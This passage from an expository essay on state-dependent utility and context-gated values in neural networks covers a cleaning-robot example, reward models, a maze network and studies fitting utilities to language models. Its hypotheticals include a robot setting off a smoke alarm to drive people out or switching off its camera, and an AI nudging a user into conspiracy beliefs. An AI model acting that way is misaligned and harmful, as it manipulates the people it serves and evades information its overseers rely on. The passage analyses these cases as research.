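The parts' own beliefs are less arbitrary. An observer who knows v_A and v_B, and is sure that neither depends on the weather, can recover those beliefs from the products in the formula. A's two products have a ratio of 0.45 to 0.05, which gives rain a probability of 0.9, and B's have a ratio of 0.15 to 0.35, which gives 0.3. An observer who is sure instead that both parts put the chance of rain at 0.6 would conclude that the agent cares more about A's project when it rains. Both observers would predict every choice correctly, so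 weights that change with the context don't necessarily mean that any values have changed.

### Telling a disagreement from a change in values

Disagreement about facts can't fully explain some patterns of weights. A's probabilities for the possible observations sum to one, and so do B's, so A can't have given every observation a higher probability than B did. Suppose the agent weights the two projects equally when it must choose before seeing the weather. If the weight on A then increases whether it rains or stays dry, something other than their different forecasts must have raised it.

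How the weights change over several days also helps show whether they record a disagreement about facts. If both parts treat the weather on different days as independent, each rainy day multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 3, and each dry day divides it by 7. After one day of each, in either order, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent's priorities depended only on today's weather, a dry day would always give 0.125 and 0.875, whatever came before. This test is weaker for a network whose context includes its earlier observations, because its weights could depend on those too. Still, weights unrelated to prediction would follow these exact multiples only by a strange coincidence.

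An experimenter who could retrain the agent might give both parts the same reliable forecast from the start. If both accepted it, they would predict the weather equally well, and their weights should stop changing with the weather. If rain still shifted weight towards A's project, the agent's priorities themselves would depend on the weather. Like Lu's method, this test assumes that the forecast affects only beliefs.

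If researchers could locate the parts inside a network and read their forecasts, they could check whether disagreement explains a shift in weights. In the rain example, the ratio of A's weight to B's is 21 times as high after rain as after a dry day, and A's odds on rain, 9 to 1, are 21 times B's odds of 3 to 7. The same check applies to the network whose weight on intact files, relative to finished tasks, rose eightfold from a test folder to a live system. For disagreement to explain that rise, the part that values intact files would need odds on meeting a live system eight times as high as those of the part that values finished tasks.

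The explanation that shifting weights on values record disagreement about facts may not apply to any existing network. Critch and Russell's theorem describes the policy that informed parties would agree on, but training involves no such agreement. In shard theory, contexts activate values, but the shards need not disagree about facts.

### A Pareto condition on events

In the rain example, a state-dependent utility came from combining two parts with different beliefs. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, derived one for a single person by treating events like members of a group. The person ranks lotteries separately for each event, supposing that it has occurred. The main axiom, extended Pareto, requires that if the person prefers lottery x to lottery y given each of two events that cannot both occur, the person also prefers x to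 y given that one or the other has occurred. Savage's businessman reasoned in the same way about the election.

They add von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for each event, at least one pair of lotteries that the person ranks the same way in every state, and some variety of tastes across three states. The person's rankings then have the form

x ≽ y given E exactly when Σ_{s in E} P(s | E) · u(x, s) ≥ Σ_{s in E} P(s | E) · u(y, s)

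where u(x, s) is the expected utility of lottery x in state s. The weights that Harsanyi's theorem gives to people here become the probabilities of states, and they change by Bayes' rule when the person learns that E has occurred.

These probabilities are still not unique, because the usual rescaling doesn't change any ranking. To make them unique, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi require two lotteries, one better than the other, each with the same value in every state. This is weaker than Savage's convention, since only two lotteries must have constant value. But, like Fishburn's assumption, it excludes a Mr Smith who would rather have nothing with his wife alive than $100 with her dead.

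## 2022 onward: Context-gated weights rewritten as a state-dependent utility

A network can weight its internal values differently in different contexts even when all its parts agree about the facts. The gated formula for shard theory describes such a network, giving each internal value v_i a weight w_i(c) that depends on the context c. If we count the context as part of the state, a single utility function that depends on the outcome and the state leads to the same choices. This rewriting works only under certain conditions, which a network could easily violate.

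### The proposition and its proof

The argument is a derivation from the definitions, not a theorem from the literature. Let a state be a full description of the relevant facts, including the context in which the network will choose, and write c(s) for the context in state s. After taking in a context c, the network gives each state a probability p(s | c), which is zero for every state with a different context. It then picks the act with the highest

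V(a, c) = Σ_i w_i(c) · Σ_s p(s | c) · v_i(a(s))

**Proposition.** Let U(x, s) = Σ_i w_i(c(s)) · v_i(x). After observing any context, an agent that maximizes the expected value of U ranks all acts exactly as the gated network does.

**Proof.** Once the agent has taken in c, the expected value of U for an act a is

Σ_s p(s | c) · U(a(s), s) = Σ_s p(s | c) · Σ_i w_i(c(s)) · v_i(a(s))

Every state with positive probability has c(s) = c, so its weights w_i(c(s)) equal w_i(c). Moving the weights outside the sum over states gives V(a, c). The two agents therefore give every act the same score.

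Economists have noticed the same two interpretations for choices without uncertainty. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016), an agent attends to only some properties of the options, and the context can affect which ones. We can describe this agent as having preferences that change with the context, or as having fixed preferences over the options as it perceives them in each context.

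The proof doesn't depend on how the context sets the weights. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, an online post, describes one shard that likes doughnuts and another that likes being thin. Their bidding power is 10 to 1 when there is a doughnut in the room, 5 to 1 when there is one next door, and 1 to 10 in front of a mirror. The post leaves open whether to add or multiply the bids when several features are present. With all three, adding gives 16 to 12 and multiplying gives 50 to 10, and the proposition holds either way.

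Because the proposition is so general, it is also no evidence for shard theory. The post suggests that a particular shard model would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behaviour, or if the only function that did so listed every situation and the agent's move in it. The second test matters more, because a function with a separate entry for every situation can fit any behaviour.

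### A cleaning robot

A robot might value clean floors and quiet, with weights that depend on whether anyone is home. Vacuuming scores 10 for clean floors and −10 for quiet, and doing nothing scores 0 for both.

| House | Weight on clean floors | Weight on quiet | Vacuum | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0 | Vacuum |
| People home | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 − 7 = −4 | 0 | Do nothing |

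In the rewritten version, the robot has a single utility function, in which a clean floor and a noisy hour are together worth 6 if the house is empty and −4 if it isn't. When the robot finds people at home, it learns which state it is in, but its utility function doesn't change.

The robot still differs from the agents in most theories of how people respond to news. For example, Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, assume that a signal changes an agent's beliefs but not its utility for outcomes. Such an agent may change its mind about a bet, but it never reverses its ranking of two certain outcomes in response to news. The robot reverses its ranking of a clean, noisy house and a dirty, quiet one when it sees that someone is home. It therefore violates Savage's P3, like a person who prefers sunglasses in general but an umbrella given rain.

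Engineers have built networks that closely fit the gated formula. One example is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It rates each answer on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network takes only the user's prompt as input and assigns each objective a weight, and the answer's overall score is the weighted sum. They aimed to give safety a large weight for prompts that could easily trigger unsafe answers and a smaller one for mathematics problems.

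The model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for a conventional model with the same Llama-3 8B base. We can't attribute the difference to the gate alone, because the conventional model was also trained on a different kind of data.

In *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), the gate also reads only the prompt, but its weights are the probabilities of answering as each of several expert models would. A robot that combined a floor-cleaning expert and a noise-avoiding expert this way would vacuum 80% of the time in an empty house, whereas the robot in the table always vacuums. Karni and Safra (2015), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, study people whose choices depend on randomly selected "states of mind". We could treat the selected expert as such a state, but it would be a fact about the robot, not the house.

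*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proposes a gate that merges the internal activations of several expert models at every layer, with weights that depend on the context. The proposition covers this gate only if the merged network chooses as though it were adding up weighted values.

### Multiplying the weights in one context

Multiplying both of the robot's weights by 5 when people are home makes them 1.5 and 3.5. Vacuuming then scores 15 − 35 = −20 instead of −4, and the robot still does nothing. Its other choices don't change either, as with any rescaling within one context.

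The proposition therefore gives a whole family of utility functions. For any positive numbers k(c) and any numbers b(c), the function

k(c(s)) · U(x, s) + b(c(s))

leads to the same choices within every context. An observer who watches the robot only after it has looked around the house can't learn whether it cares more about occupied days than empty ones. Different sets of values v_i can also produce the same U, which is a separate difficulty.

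The weights in each row of the table sum to 1 only by convention. Wang and colleagues' gate follows the same convention, and their training data could not have shown whether it was right. Training adjusted the weights so that, of two answers to the same prompt, the one people had chosen scored higher. It never compared an answer to a medical question with an answer to a request for a poem, so it provided no information about which mattered more. The size of the gap between two scores did affect training, because a larger gap means a more confident prediction of which answer people would choose. But people can agree strongly about which of two poems is better even if little is at stake.

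The same problem arises when measuring a language model's utilities in several contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) uses a model's votes between pairs of outcomes to estimate each outcome's utility score and noise level separately in each deployment context. Multiplying every score and noise level in one context by the same positive number would leave the predicted votes unchanged, so the votes can't determine a common unit across contexts. The paper also warns against standardizing the scores within each context, because that would mix real shifts with changes in the baseline.

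### Choices before the context is known

A choice the robot makes before it knows the context can reveal how much each context matters to it. Suppose that in the morning it has only enough battery charge for one tool and doesn't yet know whether anyone will be home that afternoon. It can charge the vacuum cleaner, which it will leave off if people are home, or a silent mop, which scores 5 for clean floors and 0 for quiet.

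| Tool charged | Value if the house is empty | Value if people are home | Expected value at even odds | Expected value with the occupied weights multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Silent mop | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 2.75 | 2 + 3.75 = 5.75 |

With the original weights, the robot charges the vacuum cleaner. With the larger weights, it charges the mop, although it would do the same thing as before with either tool in either context.

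In general, the value of a plan that takes act a_c in each context c is

Σ_c P(c) · k(c) · V(a_c, c)

where P(c) is the robot's probability for that context. The probability and the scale appear only as a product, so even these choices can't separate them. Consider a robot with the original weights that thinks the chance of people being home is 5/6. The vacuum cleaner is worth 1/6 × 6 = 1 to this robot and the mop is worth 1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 1.5 = 1.92. Both figures are a third of those in the last column, and the same would be true for any other pair of tools. This is the rescaling that Rubin and Arrow noticed, with contexts in place of states.

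Economists study such choices as choices between menus, where a menu is the set of options the agent will have later. The robot chooses its menu for the afternoon when it charges a tool. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), showed that an agent whose choices of menu meet certain conditions acts as if it assigned probabilities to the preferences it might later have. Its choices determine the set of these possible preferences essentially uniquely, but not their probabilities.

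One remedy is to combine choices of menu with the frequencies of the later choices. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, proved that together they determine both the beliefs and the state-dependent utility. Suppose the robot's morning choices show that an occupied house counts five times as much as an empty one, with probability included. If the robot then refuses to vacuum on half of all days, people are home half the time, so the scale must be 5. If it refuses on five days out of six, the scale must be 1. This assumes that the robot's forecasts match how often people are home. If the robot wrongly expected visitors, an observer would mistake it for one that cared more about them.

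Another remedy is to find one value whose weight never changes. Schenone (2016), in *Identifying subjective beliefs in subjective state space models*, proved a conjecture by Dekel and colleagues that if utility is a sum of separate terms and one of them is the same in every state, then choices between menus determine the beliefs.

Suppose the robot also gives a weight of 1 to avoiding wear on its motor, whether or not anyone is home. In an occupied house, it would then accept up to 0.7 units of wear to gain a unit of quiet with the original weights, and up to 3.5 units with the larger ones. An observer can now infer the scale from choices within one context, but must still assume that the weight on wear is constant. This assumption is weaker than Savage's convention that every outcome has the same utility in all states.

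### Four conditions and how the robot could break them

The proposition holds because the context that sets the weights is also a fixed fact about the state in which the outcome occurs. The table lists what this requires.

| Condition | How the robot could break it |
|---|---|
| The agent does not control the context. | It sends people out of the house, or turns off the camera that tells it whether anyone is home. |
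| The weights belong to the moment when the outcome arrives, not the moment of choice. | In the afternoon, it schedules noisy work for the evening using its afternoon weights. |
| The weights do not depend on the options offered. | It cares less about quiet when an unrelated tool is also available. |
| The gate responds to something in the world, not to wording alone. | Its weights change when its owner describes the same empty house in different words. |

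The gated network and an agent that maximizes U stop making the same choices once the robot can control the context. Suppose people are home and the robot can make them leave by setting off the smoke alarm. Under U, vacuuming the empty house is worth 6 and leaving everyone in peace is worth 0, so an agent that maximizes U would set off the alarm. The gated network scores the plan with the weights it has now, while people are still home, so it gets 3 − 7 = −4 and leaves the alarm alone.

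The agent with utility U might also leave the alarm alone if the presence of people were worth something in itself. Adding 8 to the value of every outcome in an occupied house would make staying quiet worth 8, more than the 6 from vacuuming after the alarm. The 8 is one of the constants b(c) that had no effect when the robot couldn't change the context. Drèze used this kind of influence over the context to identify utilities, but here it also means that whether the robot frightens a family out of its home depends on an arbitrary constant.

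The robot could also control its camera. Suppose the chance that people are home is 1/2, and that the gate uses the empty-house weights whenever the camera is off. With the camera on, the robot vacuums only if the house is empty, for an average score of 3. With the camera off, it always vacuums, and the empty-house weights always score this as 6. The robot therefore does better with the camera off, judged by the weights it will have. An agent that maximizes U would keep the camera on, because vacuuming without looking has an expected utility of ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, which is less than 3. Free information never lowers the expected utility of such an agent, because the agent can always ignore it.

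*Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) presents a theory of agents whose values depend on the information they choose to acquire. In one version, the utility of part of the outcome depends on both the state and the agent's choice of information. For example, a good result might be worth more to someone if it came from a well-informed decision than from luck. This theory could describe a robot whose weights depend on its camera, but the utility is no longer purely state-dependent.

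The same problem arises for AI systems that serve people whose preferences they can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, and at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. If it uses only his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but it would keep showing theories to a Bob who already believed them at the start.

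Putting Bob's preferences into the state does not resolve this. Carroll and colleagues prove that a single fixed reward function can reproduce any chosen way of scoring a whole course of events, provided that the state includes the history. The hard part is choosing the scoring rule. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges afterward. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, but many people would approve of changing Diana's preferences and not Bob's. Rewriting a network's weights as U likewise doesn't tell us whether a robot that empties the house has followed its values or got around them.

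Even if the robot can't influence the context, the context may change between the choice and the outcome. Suppose the house is empty in the afternoon, and the robot must decide then whether to schedule vacuuming for the evening, when there is a 0.9 chance that people will be home.

| Weights used | Value of scheduling the vacuuming | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Those in force when the robot chooses | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 | Schedule it |
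| Those in force when the outcome arrives | 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −3 | Don't schedule it |

An agent that maximizes U evaluates each outcome with the weights that apply when the outcome occurs. If q is the chance that people will be home, the agent values the vacuuming at 6 − 10q, so it schedules it only if q is below 0.6. A network that applies its present weights to everything it predicts values the vacuuming at 6 regardless of q.

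The charging example relied on the same condition, because in the morning the robot had to value the afternoon's results by the afternoon's weights, not the morning's. The gated formula does not guarantee this. A network could learn sensible weights for every situation and still plan badly for any situation other than its current one. The proposition is therefore safest for choices whose results arrive immediately.

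A network that uses its present weights can later prefer to reverse its own decisions. If the schedule were unlocked, the robot would cancel the evening's vacuuming only if people were home, which has a probability of 0.9. In the afternoon, it would give up as much as 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units of value to lock the schedule so that it couldn't cancel. In the evening, with people home, it would give up as much as 4 to unlock it. Noor and Yang call an agent dynamically consistent if, whenever it would choose in advance to do something on receiving a signal, it still prefers to do it when the signal arrives. An agent that maximizes U is dynamically consistent, because its best plan consists of the best act in each context.

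A preference between two options can depend on what else is available. Dietrich and List describe a dinner guest who picks a small apple over a big banana because it would be rude to take the last banana. If a small chocolate-covered pear is added to the basket, the smell makes him forget his manners and he takes the banana. No single utility for apples and bananas fits both choices. Koch and colleagues show that if a physician's utility depends on what would have happened under other treatments, the physician's preference between two treatments may depend on which other treatments exist. The physician's choices from shortlists are still consistent as long as the full list of treatments stays the same. We can still use a state-dependent utility U in such cases by counting the full list, or the smell of chocolate, as part of the state, but only if the agent doesn't choose what is on the list.

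A gate's weights can also depend on the option being scored. *PrefMoE* (2026) proposes a reward model whose gate weights several experts based on a whole trajectory, a record of what an agent saw and did. Because a completed trajectory is an outcome, the weights can depend on x as well as on s, and U(x, s) = Σ_i w_i(x, c(s)) · v_i(x) is still a state-dependent utility.

Gating becomes a problem when the weights depend on a gamble as a whole. Suppose the robot uses the empty-house weights for any option whose chance of noise is at most one half, and the occupied-house weights otherwise. A coin toss between vacuuming and doing nothing is worth ½ × 6 = 3, so the robot prefers it to doing nothing, which is worth 0. Vacuuming for certain is worth −4, so the robot prefers doing nothing to vacuuming. No expected utility function can fit both preferences, because it would have to place the coin toss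 halfway between vacuuming and doing nothing, and therefore below doing nothing.

The robot has violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. In Honda and Sun's (2024) general model, people use different utility functions to evaluate different lotteries, which they interpret as attitudes to risk that depend on the context. The model can reproduce various violations of the axiom, and no choice of states and probabilities would turn those violations into maximizing the expected value of U.

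Suppose the house is empty all day. When the owner's instructions say that "nobody is home", the robot weights clean floors at 0.8 and quiet at 0.2. When they say that "the family is out", the word "family" triggers weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Under the first wording, the robot would give up 10 units of quiet for 4 units of clean floors, a gain of 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. Under the second, it would give up 8 units of clean floors to get the 10 units of quiet back, a gain of 7 − 2.4 = 4.6. After both trades, it has 4 fewer units of clean floors and as much quiet as it started with, and the owner can repeat the cycle by rephrasing the instructions again.

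The proposition would hold if we treated the wording as part of the state. But U would then only record the robot's behaviour, and would not be a plausible account of what is valuable, since the same quiet in the same empty house would have two different values. This also conflicts with Broome's limit on redescription, because a change of words is no reason to prefer one quiet hour to another.

Under a related rule from Dietrich and List, a modeller who claims that different properties motivate an agent in two contexts must be able to point to a difference between the contexts themselves. This rule alone doesn't rule out wording as such a difference, because their contexts can include anything from the background music to whether the agent is drunk. The rule constrains the modeller only if the modeller starts with a limited list of relevant properties, and Dietrich and List advise against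 a list that includes every property imaginable.

Wording often carries information, so a gate's sensitivity to it isn't always a flaw. Someone who writes "please be quick, she can't breathe" is probably in a different situation from someone who asks calmly about asthma. The sensitivity is a flaw if the wording still changes the weights after the network has been given the facts in some other way. Wang and colleagues' gate takes its input from the model's internal representation of the prompt, and nothing in its design forces it to give the same weights to two prompts that mean the same thing. Whether it does so in practice would have to be tested.

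### What the rewriting buys

The proposition shows that a network is not incoherent merely because its weights change with the context. The trades that leave the robot worse off when only the wording changes are sensible when people actually come home. Suppose the robot gives up 10 units of quiet for 4 units of clean floors while the house is empty, then gives up 8 units of clean floors for 10 units of quiet after people return. It ends up with 4 fewer units of clean floors and no change in quiet, just as it does when only the wording changes. But now the quiet it gets back is worth more than the quiet it gave up, because people are home to enjoy it. Under U, the first trade is a gain of 1.2 and the second a gain of 4.6, and rescaling either context's weights would not turn either gain into a loss.

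A list of contexts in which a network behaves differently therefore does not show that it lacks a coherent state-dependent utility. Showing that would require evidence that the network breaks one of the conditions, for example that it cancels its own plans and ends up worse off, or that it changes its priorities when the same facts are described differently.

Under this rewriting, an agent that maximizes U should also move resources to the contexts where they count most. Take the network that runs scripts in a test folder and a live system. It weights intact files at 0.5 in the test folder and 4 in the live system, and finished tasks at 1 in both. Suppose it can make a backup in advance for only one of the two, and the backup would raise the chance of the files surviving there by 0.1.

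| Share of sessions in the live system | Value of a test-folder backup | Value of a live-system backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.040 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.040 | 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.080 |

The live system's files have eight times the weight, so the live system should get the backup if more than one session in nine takes place there. If only one session in ten does, the test folder should get it. If the network can divide its effort more finely, it should shift effort until the last unit adds the same amount in both places, after multiplying by probability and weight. The same condition determined how much health insurance to buy, with money in place of effort.

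The calculation assumes that a finished task is worth the same in both settings. If finishing a task in the live system is worth three times as much, and the other live weights are also tripled, the network should back up the live system whenever more than one session in 25 takes place there. The network's behavior within either setting would not show which figure is right. An engineer who wants the network to plan well across contexts therefore has to decide how much each context matters, or train the network on choices that involve more than one context.

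## 2023 to 2026: Experiments on networks and language models

We know the cleaning robot's weights because the example stipulates them. Researchers who study a real network have to infer its weights from its behaviour or from the numbers inside it. One group did both with a small network that looks for cheese in mazes. Later studies have mostly examined language models. Their choices are easy to collect in large numbers, but their beliefs and values are about as hard to separate as Mr Smith's.

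### Cheese or the top-right corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. Their coauthor Turner had published shard theory with Pope the year before. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner were almost the same thing, and reward could strengthen either tendency. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others.

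To find out what decided this, they took about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result from a weighted sum of features. The features were the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. On mazes held back from the fitting, the regression predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors. The remaining errors could come from other features of the maze or from chance.

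The choice of goal therefore depends on the context, but the regression doesn't show why, because two explanations fit the same 5,000 choices. The network may value both the cheese and the corner, with weights that depend on the distances, as in the gated formula. Or it may have one aim, to reach the place that gives reward, while the distances affect its estimate of where that is. Training gave it no evidence about where the reward would be once the cheese had moved, so expecting it at the corner would have been reasonable.

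The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese predicted the network's choice even after controlling for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. A state-dependent utility could reproduce this by making cheese worth more when it is close in a straight line. But a wall may separate the network from cheese two squares away, and there is no obvious reason to value that cheese more than cheese the same number of steps away down a long corridor. The network also changes this distance as it moves. If the weights on its values then shift in the way they differ between mazes, the network partly controls its own context, which breaks one of the conditions for rewriting the weights as a single utility function.

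They also inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze, and found 11 whose high values tracked the position of the cheese. They tested these 11 channels by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% of cases if it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly encode the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also encode a little other information.

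A cruder edit also redirected the network. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a large positive value, the network often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and computed an average probability per step of following the direct path to each target square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found. The network was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

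These edits are more like giving the network a false belief than a new desire, because it goes after cheese that isn't there. In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, however, the activations copied from another maze also affected how strongly the cheese influenced the network. If the other maze had cheese near the corner, the network headed for it, and if the cheese was far from the corner, the network ignored it. The same channels seem to supply both the goal's location and part of the input that sets its weight. Editing them changes both at once, so the experiment does not separate the belief from the value, even though the researchers could see and alter every number in the network.

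### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Most work on language models examines only their answers. Reviewing the evidence in *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals that nobody intended. Andrews considers the strength of this finding contested because Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested models' preferences. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though fewer in models that did more reasoning before answering.

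Fitting a utility function to one set of answers does not establish whether the same function would fit answers given in another context. When the outcomes are uncertain, it also does not identify the beliefs behind the answers. Andrews notes that Mazeika and colleagues did not test beliefs and preferences jointly.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted both at once. In this model of choice, the probability of picking option r from a menu is

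P(r) = exp(α · η_r) / Σ_j exp(α · η_j)

where η_r is the option's subjective expected utility and α measures how closely the choices follow expected utility. If α is 0, the agent picks at random, and as α grows it almost always picks the best option. The best consequence has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The agent's probabilities for the consequences of an option depend on a list of the option's features, through weights that the statistical procedure has to estimate.

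The log odds of choosing one option over another equal α times the difference between their expected utilities, η. Choices therefore provide much more information about α and η than about the probabilities and utilities that produce η. For example, an option might have three possible consequences, with a utility of 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. If their probabilities from worst to best are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the middle one has a utility of 0.5, η is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the middle one has a utility of 0.7, η is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55 again.

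This trade-off is less complete than the rescaling that Rubin and Arrow noticed, because the utilities must be the same for every option, so a change that balances out for one option will not balance out for all of them. Helzner therefore does not claim strict non-identification for choices under uncertainty in general. In simulations with 25 or 50 choices, the procedure recovered α well, but the estimates of beliefs and utilities remained imprecise, even though the simulated agents' utility did not depend on the state.

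Choices between lotteries with known probabilities should help, since they don't depend on beliefs. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of lotteries identifies the utilities. But replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with lottery choices narrowed the range of plausible utilities by only about 0.8%. A realistic amount of data can therefore be too little to determine utilities that are identified in principle.

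The real choices came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models released in 2024. In one task, the models chose which of 30 insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among 30 gambles on urns whose contents were described with varying completeness. Each menu had two to four options. Helzner tested each model on each task at five settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, and collected about 300 choices at each setting. The table gives the estimated change in α when the temperature rises by 1, with a 90% credible interval.

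| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o's α on the urns fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to about 52 at temperature 1.5. If one gamble is better than another by 0.02, this drop lowers the chance of choosing the better one from about 90% to about 74%. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the study could reliably have detected only a slope steeper than about −36, so it could have missed even an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

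Beliefs were harder to recover in these two experiments than in the simulations. Each option had 32 features, so there were 64 belief weights to estimate on the insurance task and 96 on the urn task, but 30 options provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. Helzner concludes that the data cannot determine the belief weights, however many choices the models make among the same 30 options.

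The fitted beliefs can also reflect things other than beliefs. Helzner points out that a model that avoids unknown odds would look like one with a high α and pessimistic beliefs about the urns. A network that gave more weight to some kinds of claim than others would produce a similar result, because the belief weights can take any pattern across the 30 claims. If the weight it gave a claim depended on which other claims were on the menu, no single η for that claim would fit, and the fitted α would be lower, just as if the network had chosen carelessly. The method is useful for measuring how consistent choices are, but it can't distinguish shifting values from unusual beliefs, or always from noise.

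### Comparing what a model states with what it does

An observer can ask a language model for its probabilities as well as watch its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out when the stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind the model's actions. Without assuming that they knew the model's utility, they asked whether an agent with the stated beliefs and some utility u(a, θ) for taking action a in state θ would act as the model does. The agent may choose somewhat randomly, as in Helzner's formula or in several more general ways.

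Such an agent must meet two conditions. The first is that, once we know its stated probability, its action gives us no further information about the true state. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and diagnoses the disease in 100 of them. If 45 of those 100 are ill but only 15 of the others are, the stated 30% is right on average, but the diagnoses contain information that it leaves out. Random diagnoses would not produce this pattern, because they are unrelated to who is ill.

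The second condition is that a higher stated probability must move the agent towards actions that are relatively better in that state. If d_a is the utility of action a when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is well, and q_a(p) is the chance that the agent takes action a when it states p, then

Σ_a q_a(p) · d_a

must not fall as p rises, for some set of values d_a that are not all equal. The researchers don't know the d_a, so they search for values that make the sum rise. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient, apart from a technical allowance in how the agent randomizes. If the answers meet both, no further test of the same data could rule out that the stated probabilities are the agent's beliefs.

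They tried this on four diagnostic tasks, for structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Cases for the first two tasks came from real records, and cases for the other two came from a paediatric expert's probability models. They sampled 200 cases for each task and repeated the questions five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that one answer could not influence the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The table shows how much adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis, averaged over the four tasks.

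| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

A more sensitive statistical test rejected the first condition in all 16 combinations of model and task, though in some the violation was too small to matter in practice. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, for example, knowing the action did not improve the prediction at all. The second condition was violated less often. The sum clearly rose with the stated probability in nine combinations and may have stayed flat somewhere in six, and only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly violated the condition. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities are imperfect summaries of what the models act on, but that the gap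 is fairly small for the strongest models.

Yamin and colleagues' tests let the utility depend on the action and the true state, but not on other facts about the patient. Without this limit, any behaviour could be explained by giving utility 1 to whatever the model did in each case and 0 to everything else. But the limit excludes agents whose values depend on the context. Suppose the model sincerely gives all 200 patients a 30% chance, but considers it worse to miss the disease in an older patient and so diagnoses the 100 older ones. If 45 of the older patients and 15 of the younger ones are ill, the figures are the same as before. The model fails the first condition, although it has honestly reported its beliefs and differs from the agents in the theorem only in what it cares about. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could not tell whether such a model has different values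 for older patients or different beliefs about them, and choose to count whatever predicts the state as part of the belief.

Passing the first condition doesn't rule out context-dependent values either. If the model's stated probabilities were exactly right given everything it knew about each patient, older and younger patients with a stated probability of 30% would be ill equally often. The model could then treat older patients with much more care, and its actions would still not help predict who was ill beyond the stated probability. The test detects a difference in values only when that difference is correlated with something about the illness that the stated probability misses.

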